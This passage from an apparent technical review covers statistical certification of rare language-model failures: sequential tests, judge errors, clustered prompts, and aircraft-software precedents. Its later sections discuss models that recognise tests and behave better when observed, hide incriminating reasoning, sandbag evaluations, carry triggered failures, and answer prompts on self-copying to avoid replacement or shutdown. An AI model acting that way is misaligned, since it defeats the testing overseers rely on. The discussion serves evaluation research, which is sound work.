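*Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Hsu and Shekhar, 2026) combines predictions from past models with betting, so that the tester can stop at any time. In simulations of several kinds of new model on 500 questions, there was no single best way to choose questions, and random choice was often competitive. One reason is that a question with a very small chance of selection can produce a huge correction, so the tester has to bet cautiously to avoid going bankrupt.

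| Method | What it saves | Quantity covered | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | Model runs and grades | One model's accuracy on a fixed set of questions | Approximate, for large samples and a fixed budget |
| *CELEUS* | Grades only, since the model must answer every question | One model's average error rate, including on new questions from the same source | Holds at any sample size and stopping time |
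| Hsu and Shekhar | Model runs and grades | One model's average chance of a correct answer on a fixed set of questions | Holds at any sample size and stopping time |

### From one average to many certificates

All three guarantees cover a single average. A tester could apply the same methods to each of 100 properties and use the union bound, but every property would then need its own interval at an error limit of 0.05%.

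*Target-Aware Sequential Inference* (Hait, 2026) analyzes a simple case with $J$ equally important groups. For the same total number of trials, keeping a valid interval for every group makes the interval for the overall average at least $\sqrt J$ times as wide as pooling the groups would. Reaching a conclusion therefore takes on the order of $J$ times as many trials. Even if a fivefold saving carried over to each of 100 properties, testing them all would still take roughly 20 times as many trials as testing one average without the saving.

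The stricter error limit also makes approximate guarantees less reliable. Wu and colleagues' 95% intervals fell less than one percentage point short of 95% coverage at their smallest budgets. That hardly matters when the error limit is 5%, but when the limit is 0.05%, a shortfall of even a tenth of a point would be twice the limit. Exact intervals are not yet practical for their method. They calculate that with 1,200 questions, a simple exact 95% interval would extend 157 percentage points either side of the estimate.

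An e-process can meet the stricter limit without such approximations. *Prediction-Powered E-Values* (2025) shows how to add easily obtained predictions to any test based on e-values, and its method lets the tester improve the predictor during the test. The tester can still certify each of 100 properties when the wealth for that property reaches 2,000.

### Borrowing strength from related properties

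Results for one property can also be evidence about another. Suppose ten properties all concern invented sources, such as citations, quotations and case law, and each is tested in 100 trials with no failures. Separately, each set of trials supports an upper bound of about 3% on the failure rate. If the ten rates were known to be identical, the tester could pool the 1,000 trials and get a bound of 0.3% for every property.

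Nobody knows that the rates are identical. A *hierarchical model* assumes instead that they come from a common distribution, and estimates from the data how much they vary. In the most common version for pass-or-fail results, the estimate for a property with $x$ failures in $n$ trials is

$$\frac{x+a}{n+a+b}.$$

The numbers $a$ and $b$ describe the related properties and act like $a$ extra failures and $b$ extra passes. They are large when the related properties have similar rates.

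Suppose a tester has many related properties with rates close to 0.1%, and the fitted values are $a=1$ and $b=999$. A new property with 100 clean trials then gets a 95% upper bound of about 0.27%, which would take about 1,100 clean trials without the data from related properties.

Suppose the new property is unusual and has a true failure rate of 3%. In 100 trials it fails three times, as expected. The hierarchical estimate is 4/1,100, or 0.36%, and the upper bound is about 0.70%. At a tolerance of 1%, the tester would certify a property that failed in 3% of its trials. Only six or more failures in 100 trials would prevent certification, so the property would be certified about 92% of the time. The bound's 95% level applies to properties that come from the fitted distribution, and this one doesn't.

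*Low-rank models* borrow strength in a more flexible way. The model that Wu and colleagues fitted gives each language model a short list of numbers $u$, roughly its abilities, and each question a matching list $v$, the abilities it requires. The probability of a correct answer is

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-u\cdot v}}.$$

A tester could do the same with properties. If past models that invented citations also tended to invent quotations, a few trials of one behavior would help predict the other. This can save many trials when a few underlying weaknesses explain most failures. But a new kind of training could break the link between the two behaviors and make the prediction wrong.

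Wu and colleagues note that guarantees taken directly from a low-rank model hold only if that model is correct. They use it only to choose questions and make predictions, which they then correct with real answers. In their tests, coverage stayed close to 95% for both newer and older AI models. In Hsu and Shekhar's simulations, a new model unlike the past ones mainly made the test take longer. A tester can likewise safely use related properties to decide where to look first. But each property's certificate should still come from that property's own trials, unless the certificate states what the tester assumes about related properties.

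### When almost every trial passes

The savings reported above are for average accuracy, where errors are common, and they shrink quickly when failures are rare. The table applies the formulas of Chen and colleagues to a judge that catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags 1% of good responses, assuming unlimited grades from the judge.

| True failure rate | Flagged responses that are real failures | Expert grades saved |
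|---|---|---|
| 30% | 97% | 83% |
| 10% | 91% | 80% |
| 1% | 48% | 42% |
| 0.1% | 8% | 7% |

The judge is equally good in every row, but at a failure rate of 0.1% it raises about 11 false alarms for every failure it catches, so its grades provide little information about the true rate. Chen and colleagues saw this in real data on skin cancer, where 1.8% of the images showed a melanoma. Their best image model ranked the images by risk reasonably well, yet it only reduced the number of confirmed diagnoses needed from 1,334 to 1,296.

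*Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves that if the judge makes at least as many mistakes as the model it is grading, no unbiased method of this kind can save more than half of the expert grades. A judge that makes a fraction $\varepsilon$ as many mistakes as the model can reduce the number of expert grades needed by a factor of at most $2/\varepsilon$. For a model that fails once in 1,000 trials, a tenfold reduction would require a judge that is wrong at most once in 5,000. High agreement with experts doesn't guarantee any saving. For example, a judge that passed everything would agree with the experts on 99.9% of this model's responses but wouldn't reduce the number of expert grades needed.

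*PPI++* has a further problem when the experts find no failures. Its $\lambda$ depends on how the judge's grades and the experts' grades vary together. If every expert grade is a pass, they don't vary together, so $\lambda$ is zero and the judge's grades don't affect the estimate. The estimated failure rate and its standard error are then both zero, which gives the same false certainty as the textbook formula.

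An exact test avoids that error but saves almost no expert grading. Suppose the tolerance is 1% and the judge flags 2% of responses. If the tester assumes nothing about the judge, all the real failures could be among the 98% it passed. To rule out a failure rate above 1%, experts would have to grade 293 unflagged responses and find no failures, compared with 299 responses if they were chosen at random without using the judge. The tester also still has to check the flagged responses.

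Doing better requires evidence about how many failures the judge misses. Feng and colleagues estimate the judge's error rates from human grades and account for the uncertainty in those estimates, so the limit on false certificates holds at any sample size. They derive the conditions under which this beats grading by humans alone. They also measure the "Oracle Gap", which is how much the probability of passing falls because the judge's error rates are estimated rather than known. The estimates have to come partly from real failures, which a good model rarely produces. If the judge catches 59 out of 59 known failures, the tester can conclude that it catches at least 95% of failures like those, but the new model may fail in other ways.

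The formula that *CELEUS* uses to extend its results to new questions is also too coarse for rare failures. With the 68,221 movie reviews, the formula, which is based on Hoeffding's inequality, adds 0.57 percentage points to each side of the interval, even if the tester grades every answer. Reducing that to 0.1 points would take about 2.2 million questions, whereas the zero-failure rule can certify a failure rate of 0.1% with 2,995 trials.

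A cheap judge is much more useful for finding violations. If a model fails 1% of the time, an expert reading random responses finds a failure in about one of every 100, but an expert reading only the responses flagged by the judge in the table finds a failure in about half. In 10,000 random responses, the judge would flag about 190, and experts would confirm about 90 as failures. That is enough to show that the model's failure rate is above 0.5%, even if the judge missed others.

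## Related prompts, grading errors and unrepresentative tests

Every sample size so far rests on three assumptions: the trials are independent, the grades are correct, and the trials come from the situations that the certificate covers. Real tests often violate all three. The error budget $\delta$ doesn't cover this, because it limits only the risk of an unlucky sample. Related prompts and grading errors mostly raise the number of trials needed. Unrepresentative tests can make a certificate irrelevant to deployment no matter how many trials the tester runs.

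### Related prompts

To get 299 prompts, testers usually write a dozen templates and vary the names, wording or topic, so prompts from the same template tend to pass or fail together. The *intra-cluster correlation*, $\rho$, measures this tendency as the share of the total variance in the results that comes from differences between templates. It ranges from 0, when results from the same template are no more alike than results from different templates, to 1, when the prompts from each template all pass or all fail.

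The *design effect* is the factor by which clustering increases the variance of the measured failure rate. For templates with $k$ prompts each, it is

$$1+(k-1)\rho.$$

*Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) sets this out for language models and adds that the average cluster size works reasonably well for $k$ when templates differ in size. With 25 prompts per template and $\rho = 0.1$, the design effect is 3.4, so Kaur calculates that the sample is worth about 29% of its nominal size. Adding more prompts to the same templates soon stops helping, because one template can never be worth more than $1/\rho$ independent trials, or ten in this case.

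Measured correlations can be much higher. In *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark on industrial maintenance, each underlying rule generates about 45 questions, and $\rho$ averages 0.896 across 30 models. The benchmark therefore provides about as much information as 130 independent questions, and the margin of error on a typical score grows from 1.2 to 7.5 percentage points. Asking the same question repeatedly has a similar effect. *Who Gets Named* (2026) collected 20 answers to each of 120 prompts. The correlation within prompts was 0.258, so the 2,400 answers provided about as much information as 407 independent ones.

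The design effect describes variance, so it gives only a rough sample size for a test with no failures. Kaur recommends modeling the correlation with a *beta-binomial* distribution, in which each template has its own failure rate, drawn from a beta distribution. With $\rho = 0.1$, an AI model that fails 1% of the time passes all 300 prompts from 12 templates about 23% of the time, compared with 5% if the prompts were independent. The table shows how many prompts are needed to reduce that probability to 5%, with 25 prompts per template.

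| How failures cluster | Templates | Prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 12 | 299 |
| Beta-binomial, $\rho = 0.1$ | 25 | 625 |
| Only about 9% of templates ever cause failures, $\rho = 0.1$ | 34 | 850 |
| Whole templates pass or fail, $\rho = 1$ | 299 | 7,475 |

The third row is the worst case for that value of $\rho$. Multiplying 299 by the design effect gives about 1,017 prompts, which is more than enough for either pattern with $\rho = 0.1$.

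Clustering also increases the number of prompts needed to certify many properties. With 100 properties and the Bonferroni correction, the beta-binomial model requires 62 templates and 1,550 prompts per property, or 155,000 prompts in all, compared with 75,700 if the prompts were independent.

A tester can estimate $\rho$ by checking whether failures cluster in a few templates, but this is impossible when there are no failures. The tester could instead estimate $\rho$ from a weaker model's failures on the same templates, though the correlation may differ between models. Writing 299 different templates and using one prompt from each removes the need to estimate $\rho$, provided the templates are independent draws.

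### Stating what counts as a trial

The 2023 Claude 2 model card shows how much the unit of analysis matters. It reports four flagged prompts out of 328, with five responses to each prompt. Dividing the four flagged prompts by all 1,640 responses, instead of by the 328 prompts, would lower the upper bound from about 2.8% to about 0.56%, and a tester might then certify a tolerance of 1%.

The 0.56% is wrong because it divides a count of prompts by a count of responses. If one harmful response was enough to flag a prompt, there could have been 4 to 20 harmful responses, a rate of 0.24% to 1.2%. According to the card, one flagged prompt disrupted the model in about half of its sampled responses. Kaur points out that this describes intra-cluster correlation in words.

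A single trial can also span many prompts. An expert who sends a model 100 prompts, choosing each one after reading the last answer, has run one trial of that attack strategy. Kaur argues that a second trial requires starting again with a different operator or random seed and carrying nothing over from the first. Counting the 100 prompts as separate trials would make a result with no failures look like much stronger evidence than it is.

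### Grading errors

A judge can miss a real failure or flag a good response. Its *sensitivity*, $s$, is the share of failures that it flags, and its *specificity*, $c$, is the share of good responses that it passes. If the true failure rate is $q$, the judge flags a share

$$f = sq + (1-c)(1-q)$$

of all responses. Solving for $q$ gives the standard correction, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

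$$q = \frac{f+c-1}{s+c-1}.$$

Uncorrected grades can overstate or understate a model's failure rate. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a judge that passes 30% of bad responses and rejects 10% of good ones. With this judge, a model that fails 1% of the time would appear to fail 10.6% of the time, and one that fails half the time would appear to fail 40% of the time.

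Missed failures only moderately increase the number of trials needed for a certificate. Suppose a judge catches 80% of failures and never flags a good response. At a true failure rate of 1%, it flags 0.8% of responses, so the tester needs 373 trials without a flag instead of 299.

False flags are a bigger problem at strict tolerances. Suppose the judge wrongly flags 1% of good responses and the tolerance is 0.1%. In 2,995 trials, a perfect model would get about 30 flags, and its chance of getting none would be about one in 12 trillion. The tester can fix this by having experts review every flag and counting only confirmed failures. If the judge also misses 20% of failures, the test needs 3,744 trials and about 37 reviews.

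Subtracting the expected false flags instead of reviewing them would require a lot of expert grading. At a failure rate of 0.1%, this judge flags 1.079% of responses, compared with 1% for a perfect model, so the tester would have to know the false-flag rate to within 0.08 percentage points. Even with unlimited judge grades, experts would have to grade about 43,000 good responses to measure that rate precisely enough for a perfect model to have an even chance of passing. They could certify the model directly by grading 2,995 responses.

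Feng and colleagues built their certification test on this kind of correction. Their synthetic experiments used a tolerance of 25%, 100 human grades and 10,000 judge grades. By their formula, a judge that catches 80% of failures and wrongly flags 1% of good responses would improve on human grading alone at a tolerance of 25% and a true failure rate of 20%, but would do worse at a tolerance of 1% and a true rate of 0.5%. They say their limit on false certificates holds at any sample size, but their theorem includes an error term that vanishes only as the samples grow. They also warn that the approximation may be imprecise when failures are rare.

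### Measuring the judge for every property

A judge that recognizes an invented citation may still miss bad medical advice, so the tester has to measure its sensitivity for each property, using outputs already known to be failures. If the judge catches all 14 of 14 such outputs for a property, the tester can conclude with 95% confidence that it catches at least 80% of failures of that kind.

On a list of 100 properties, each sensitivity estimate is another claim that could be wrong. If the tester splits each property's 0.05% error limit equally between the judge's sensitivity and the model's failure rate, the judge must catch 38 out of 38 known failures for each property, and the model needs 1,033 trials without a confirmed failure, up from 757. All 100 properties together require 103,300 trials and 3,800 known failures. A judge with a true sensitivity of 95% would catch all 38 only about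 14% of the time, so the tester would need more known failures and would have to allow some misses.

Finding those failures in the model under test would require much of the expert review that the judge is meant to replace. At a failure rate of 1%, experts would have to read about 3,800 responses per property to find 38. The tester could use failures from other models instead, but the judge may detect those at a different rate.

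*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) found large differences of this kind. It summarized each judge by $J = s+c-1$, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose flags are unrelated to the truth. On biology questions from MMLU-Pro, one judge had a $J$ of 0.18 when grading Gemma 3 12B and 0.53 when grading Qwen 2.5 7B. On math questions, the difference was small enough to be due to chance. Using one model's correction for both can reverse the comparison between them, and in one subject it led to a confident conclusion in the wrong direction.

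The danger for a certificate is that the judge's sensitivity drops on a new model. If the judge caught 80% of the old model's failures but catches only 40% of the new one's, 373 unflagged responses support an upper bound of 2% on the failure rate instead of 1%. Lee and colleagues show that their correction still works when the share of good responses changes, as long as the judge's error rates stay the same. Fiedler's results show that the tester needs to check this by having experts grade some responses from each model.

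Statistical tests on uncorrected judge scores can give false positives even when the judge agrees closely with experts, as Arawjo found in simulations. For several common measures of agreement on rating scales, the risk was greatest when agreement was between 0.80 and 0.90, which researchers often call "almost perfect". On pass-or-fail grades, higher agreement reduced the risk but didn't eliminate it. Arawjo recommends prediction-powered inference instead, and his software requires at least 15 human grades. That minimum is meant for comparing conditions and is far too small to measure how often a judge misses rare failures.

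Asking the same judge to grade each response several times helps little, because the judge tends to repeat its mistakes. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), ten grades of the same item on one benchmark gave as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent grades. The design effect applies here too, with each response as a cluster of grades.

### Unrepresentative tests

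Suppose a model always fails when a user attaches a long document, and only one test prompt in 10,000 has one attached. The model's failure rate on the test distribution is 0.01%, so a certificate that this rate is below 1% is correct. But if half of real users attach long documents, the model fails at least half the time in deployment. Kaur uses a similar argument to show that a clean test places no upper bound on the deployment failure rate without a *linking assumption*, a stated relationship between the test and deployment distributions.

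One useful linking assumption limits how much more common any situation can be in deployment than in the test. If no kind of situation that the test covers is more than $w$ times as common in deployment, and situations that the test never includes make up a share $u$ of deployment, then

$$q_{\text{deployment}} \le w\,q_{\text{test}} + u.$$

With $w = 10$ and $u = 0$, certifying a failure rate below 1% in deployment requires certifying a rate below 0.1% on the test, which takes 2,995 clean trials instead of 299. If $u$ is 2%, the tester can't certify 1% this way with any number of trials. Estimating $w$ and $u$ requires data on real use, and even then the tester has to decide which differences between situations matter.

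Kaur compared the wording of two public sets of harmful requests, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of chatbot conversations. By two measures of text similarity, prompts within the benchmarks were 3.1 to 3.5 times as similar to each other as to the real queries. The two benchmarks were also about as different from each other as from the real queries, so using both doesn't guarantee broad coverage.

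This comparison shows that the benchmarks don't represent ordinary use, and their designers never intended them to. Kaur notes that they could still resemble real attacks, but that there seems to be no large public collection of real attacks to compare them with. Differences in wording don't determine $w$, because two prompts with different wording may test the same weakness.

Safety tests also may not show how a model would behave as an agent. Many describe a situation in a paragraph and ask the model what it would do. In *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026) contrast a question about whether a model would secretly copy itself to avoid replacement with what an agent at a company might see. The news of its replacement would be in one email among lunch plans, office chat and a fire safety policy, and nobody would list copying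 itself as an option. They argue that inferring an agent's behavior from such a question assumes both that the model's answers carry over to an agent with tools and that its behavior carries over across real situations. They acknowledge that the first assumption is still an open empirical question.

Replaying real conversations narrows these gaps. For behaviors whose rates changed by at least a factor of 1.5 between releases, Williams and colleagues predicted the direction of the change correctly 92% of the time with this method, compared with 54% using deliberately difficult prompts covering the same categories. Most predicted rates were within a factor of two to five of the real ones. But for GPT-5.4, their forecasts were no more accurate overall than assuming no change from the previous model.

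The largest error, the 21-fold underestimate of calculator hacking, seems to have come mainly from differences between the simulated and real tools. Williams and colleagues estimate that their worst error would have been about 2.5-fold if the simulated environment had matched production perfectly. A tester who wanted to certify 1% in deployment and allow for another 21-fold underestimate would need 6,290 clean simulated trials. The 21-fold figure comes from one release and 20 kinds of behavior, so future errors could be larger.

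### Models that recognize a test

A test can match real use closely and still mislead if the model recognizes it as a test. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, showed 12 models 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use, and asked which were which. They scored each model by the chance that it rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would give 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. In each of the three commercial families, the newest model scored highest.

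Those scores measure what models can do when asked. They don't show that a model thinks about being tested during an ordinary task, or that it behaves differently as a result. The evidence on behavior is mixed. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that Anthropic found that suppressing Claude Sonnet 4.5's tendency to mention being tested made it more likely to misbehave in some scenarios. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites an experiment in which adding or removing thoughts about being tested from a model's written reasoning changed how often it took covert actions. It also cites a 2026 study of open-weight models in which adding or removing these thoughts had at most small effects on the models' answers.

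Suppose a model recognizes 90% of tests, behaves perfectly in those, and never mistakes real use for a test. A true failure rate of 1% in deployment then appears as 0.1% in testing, so the tester needs 2,995 trials without a failure instead of 299. If the model recognizes every test, no number of trials is enough. The union bound doesn't help, because a single tendency to behave well when observed could make every certificate on the list false.

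A model that recognizes a test can also behave worse than it would in deployment. Li and colleagues note that a model may misbehave in a simulation because it infers that its actions have no consequences. The developer would then miss out on certificates that the model should have received.

Developers and evaluators have already withheld results because models seemed to recognize that they were being tested. Willison (2025) quotes Anthropic's explanation for not reporting full results for Claude Haiku 4.5 on scenarios involving blackmail, murder and framing someone for a crime. The model often said that it was being tested, and because the suite consisted of many variants of only three scenarios, Anthropic expected that the model usually recognized them even when it didn't say so. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to give an alignment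 assessment of a frontier model because the model mentioned being tested too often.

Searching a model's reasoning for such remarks gives only a lower bound on recognition. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model is less likely than its predecessor to include incriminating information in its reasoning. It could also underperform on evaluations without being caught when testers instructed it to. A September 2026 update to the card adds that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings.

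A tester can measure how much a suite looks like a test to the model and compare that with real conversations. Williams and colleagues found that their replayed conversations came much closer to real traffic on this measure than traditional tests did. A suite that looks like real use could still miss important situations, so the most direct check is to measure the same property after release. If experts find 16 or more failures in 1,000 independent, randomly chosen production trials, the developer can conclude at the 5% level that the real failure rate is above 1%, regardless of the earlier certificate.

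## Failures too rare to certify by sampling

Checking a model after release can reveal a failure that happens 1% of the time, but for a few behaviors, such as helping someone make a nerve agent, a developer may want a tolerance of one in a million. Certifying a single property to that tolerance takes about 3 million trials without a failure. Certifying 100 properties with the Bonferroni correction takes about 7.6 million per property, or 760 million in total if each property has its own trials. A service that answers a billion queries a day would still be allowed 1,000 failures a day at this tolerance.

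A developer may be able to generate 7.6 million short responses, but grading them is harder. If a judge model wrongly flags 1% of good responses, experts have to review about 76,000 flags per property. At one minute per flag, reviewing the flags for 100 properties would take about 63 years of full-time work.

### The precedent in aircraft software

Engineers faced this problem decades ago, when computers began to control aircraft. The usual requirement for civil airliners was less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

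Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how long it would take to test for a similar requirement, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight. A system that just meets it fails about once every 10 billion hours, so the first failure would take 1.14 million years on average to appear when testing one copy, or 114 years when testing 10,000 copies at once.

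Butler and Finelli also considered *reliability growth models*, which extrapolate from the bugs that engineers have already found and fixed. In one experimental program, the failure rate fell from 98% of inputs to 0.08% over the first six bugs. If that trend continued, engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the requirement, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. They also couldn't check that the trend continues, because a model that is accurate at moderate reliability may be wrong at very high reliability. Butler and Finelli concluded that engineers must either accept weaker requirements or give up on establishing reliability by experiment, and neither option appealed to them.

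Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion with a Bayesian calculation. If an observer starts with no opinion about the failure rate and sees $t_0$ hours without a failure, the probability of surviving another $t$ hours is

$$\frac{t_0}{t_0+t}.$$

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the chance of another 1,000 is therefore one half. The observer has to see a billion failure-free hours to have even odds of a billion more. An observer who wants even odds of a million failure-free hours, but will test for only 1,000, essentially has to believe before testing that failures are that rare.

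A good development process is weaker evidence of reliability than people tend to assume. If all ten products a company has made with its method were reliable enough, the same kind of calculation gives the next one an 11/12 chance of being reliable enough, which leaves about an 8% chance that it isn't. Littlewood and Strigini found that combining this evidence with test results helps, but nowhere near enough to meet the strictest requirements.

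Tests have become much cheaper since then. In a 2011 retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini wrote that fast computers can now simulate very extensive testing, so other doubts matter more, such as whether the software that runs and grades the tests can be trusted. They also objected to readers who said they had set a fixed numerical limit on what anyone can validate. The limit depends on the system and on how much testing its developer can afford.

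### How little a clean run may show

Kaur calculates such a limit for AI evaluations. The calculation compares two possibilities: the model fails at a worrying rate $p$, or at an acceptable rate $rp$, where $r$ is a fraction such as one half. The *likelihood ratio* of a clean run is its probability under the first possibility divided by its probability under the second:

$$\Lambda = \left(\frac{1-p}{1-rp}\right)^n \approx e^{-np(1-r)}.$$

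The test multiplies the odds that the model has the worrying failure rate, rather than the acceptable one, by the likelihood ratio $\Lambda$. If the worrying rate is 0.1%, the acceptable rate is 0.05%, and the model completes 520 prompts without a failure, $\Lambda$ is 0.77. Someone who began at 50% would still think it 44% likely that the model has the worrying rate.

Suppose the tester wants a clean run to multiply the odds by $\tau$ or less, and can afford at most $N$ trials. Solving for $p$ gives the lowest worrying rate for which this is possible:

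$$p_{\min} \approx \frac{-\ln\tau}{N(1-r)}.$$

For $N = 100{,}000$ and $r = \tau = 0.5$, this is about 1.4 in 100,000. If the worrying rate is lower, even 100,000 clean trials can't halve the odds that the model is the worrying one. Halving the odds is a weak standard, and cutting them by a factor of 100 requires a worrying rate of at least 9.2 in 100,000.

Kaur derives $\tau$ from the stakes. If releasing an unsafe model is $L$ times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and the odds that the model is unsafe are $O_0$ before testing, the tester should release it only if $\Lambda$ is at most $\tau = 1/(LO_0)$. With $L = 100$ and even odds, $\tau$ is 0.01. Reaching that threshold takes 915 clean trials if the worrying failure rate is 1%, and about 9.2 million if it is one in a million. But if the odds before testing were 1 to 100, $\tau$ would be 1 and the developer could release the model without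 testing it, so for rare failures the prior opinion may matter more than the test.

Which failures are too rare to certify by sampling also depends on how many trials are feasible. A limit of 100,000 trials is high for agent runs that last several hours but low for short prompts. Observing 7.6 million trials without a failure would cut the odds of a one-in-a-million failure rate by a factor of about 45.

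When failures are rare, a single failure can be much stronger evidence than a clean run. If the worrying failure rate is 1 in 100,000 and the acceptable rate is half that, one failure in 520 prompts nearly doubles the odds that the model fails at the worrying rate, while a clean run lowers them by only about 0.3%. If the worrying rate is 1% and the acceptable rate is again half that, one failure in 520 prompts lowers the odds, because a model would fail about five times at the worrying rate and about three times at the acceptable rate.

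### Tests that separate safe models from unsafe ones

The same formula shows how a tester can get far more evidence from each trial. Suppose a trial is a whole campaign in which an expert tries to make the model misbehave. Let $q_1$ be the chance that a campaign succeeds against an unsafe model, and $q_0$ the chance that it succeeds against an acceptable one. Each failed campaign multiplies the odds that the model is unsafe by

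$$\frac{1-q_1}{1-q_0}.$$

If $q_1$ is 90% and $q_0$ is 10%, one failed campaign cuts the odds by a factor of nine, and three cut them by a factor of 729. Kaur calculates that a fixed set of prompts would need about 4,400 clean trials to match one failed campaign when the worrying rate is 0.1%.

A failed campaign is evidence that a model is acceptable only if the campaign succeeds more often against unsafe models than against acceptable ones. Even if its success rate against unsafe models is high, when it also succeeds against 85% of acceptable models, five failed campaigns provide less evidence than one did before. Published attack success rates usually don't include this comparison.

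To measure $q_1$, the tester needs a *positive control*, a reference model known to have the dangerous behavior. Kaur notes that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report how often their procedures succeed on them. Measuring $q_0$ is harder because it requires models already known to be acceptable.

Small control experiments can still be useful. Suppose a campaign succeeds in all ten attempts on the unsafe reference and in none of ten on an acceptable one. The 95% lower bound on $q_1$ is then 74%, and the 95% upper bound on $q_0$ is 26%. Using these cautious values, each failed campaign against the new model cuts the odds by a factor of about 2.9.

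This assumes that the new model is as easy to catch as the reference. If the developer trained the reference to misbehave, that training may have made the behavior unusually easy to trigger, and a new model that recognizes the test could hide the behavior. The campaign may show that the new model probably lacks a dangerous tendency, but it can't certify a rate below one in a million for failures in ordinary use, some of which may be unrelated to that tendency.

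### Forecasting from a small test

A passing response can still contain information about how close the model came to failing. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use this information in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* to predict failures too rare to appear in a test set. They measure each query's *elicitation probability*, the chance that the model's response shows the unwanted behavior. They can estimate it by sampling many responses. If the unwanted response is one specific sentence, they can calculate its probability directly from the model's output probabilities, so they can detect a one-in-a-million chance without taking a million samples.

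Most of the risk often comes from the few queries with the highest elicitation probabilities. To predict how high these will go in a larger set of queries, Jones and colleagues convert each probability $p$ into a score,

$$\psi = -\ln(-\ln p),$$

which rises with $p$. *Extreme value theory*, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, says that the maximum of many kinds of random quantity tends toward one of three distributions. They assume that these scores follow the one called the Gumbel distribution. In its upper tail,

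$$\ln P(\psi > z) \approx az + b,$$

where $a$ is negative. They fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to rarer queries.

Each tenfold increase in the number of queries shrinks $-\ln p$ by the same factor, where $p$ is the elicitation probability. Suppose one query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least $10^{-6}$, and one in 1,000 has at least $10^{-4}$. The exponent shrinks by a third, from 6 to 4, so it should shrink by a third again with each further tenfold increase.

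| Queries | Highest elicitation probability to expect | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0001% | Measured |
| 1,000 | 0.01% | Measured |
| 10,000 | 0.2% | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1.7% | Forecast |
| 1,000,000 | 6.5% | Forecast |

The highest probability is only one measure of risk. If the model responds once to each of $n$ queries with elicitation probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_n$, the chance of at least one failure is

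$$1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i).$$

With a million queries at one in a million each, this is 63%, even though no single query is likely to cause a failure.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with up to 100,000 machine-written queries for each. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Over a wider range of models and test sizes, 72% were that close, and the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude (a factor of about 50), so some forecasts must have been very far off. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores rather than only the highest ten.

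They also forecast how many queries would have an elicitation probability above a threshold such as 50%, using test sets that contained few or no such queries. These forecasts were typically off by a factor of six or seven, while the simpler method was off by a factor of at least 2,000.

A second experiment used 100,000 system prompts, the instructions that a developer gives a model before a conversation starts. The model answered multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere. Forecasts of the highest probability of a bad answer were off by 5 percentage points on average. The error was 14 points when no prompt in the test set had raised the probability of a bad answer above 50%, which is when a developer most needs a forecast.

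The method assumes that deployment queries come from the same distribution as test queries, and that the ten highest scores already show the shape of the tail. Suppose one query in 10,000 uses a phrase that always makes the model fail, while all other queries are nearly harmless. A test of 1,000 queries has a 90% chance of missing the phrase. The forecast would then be far too low, because the other scores contain no information about the phrase's effect.

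So the result is a forecast rather than a certificate, and it has no error probability $\delta$. Jones and colleagues list uncertainty estimates as future work. They checked forecasts over at most three orders of magnitude. They expect the method to extend to billions of queries, but Butler and Finelli's objection also applies here, since accuracy at 90,000 queries doesn't establish accuracy at a billion. A developer can still use the forecasts to decide which of 100 properties need more testing or closer monitoring.

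### When tests seldom meet the conditions for failure

*Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) studies *black-box* evaluations, in which the tester sees only the model's inputs and outputs. It considers a model that behaves exactly like a safe one except under some trigger condition, which occurs in a share $\varepsilon$ of test inputs and a much larger share $\delta_d$ of deployment inputs. One of its examples is a self-driving car that developers rarely tested in snow, bought by someone who lives in a snowy region.

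If no test meets the trigger, the safe and unsafe models produce identical results. Any estimate of the deployment failure rate must then be badly wrong for at least one of them. If the unsafe model always fails under the trigger and neither model fails otherwise, the average error after $m$ random tests is, for one of the two models, at least

$$\frac{\delta_d}{4}(1-\varepsilon)^m.$$

Suppose the trigger occurs in one test in a million but in 1% of real use. After 100,000 tests, the error is still at least 0.23 percentage points, about 2,300 times a tolerance of one in a million.

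Choosing each test in light of earlier results doesn't necessarily help. Srivastava constructs triggers scattered so randomly that each new query has the same small chance of hitting one, whatever the tester has learned. With $\varepsilon$ at one in a million, 100,000 queries have at most a 10% chance of finding a trigger. In another construction, the deployment environment has a secret key that lets it trigger the failure on every input. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no tester without the key can find a trigger in a realistic amount of time.

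Access to the model's internals could get around the problem. A *probe* is a program that reads the model's internal activity and reports whether the trigger condition is present. Its quality $\gamma$ is the measure already used for judge models, sensitivity plus specificity minus one. Srivastava's formula for estimating the deployment failure rate to within $\varepsilon_R$, with error probability $\eta$, requires

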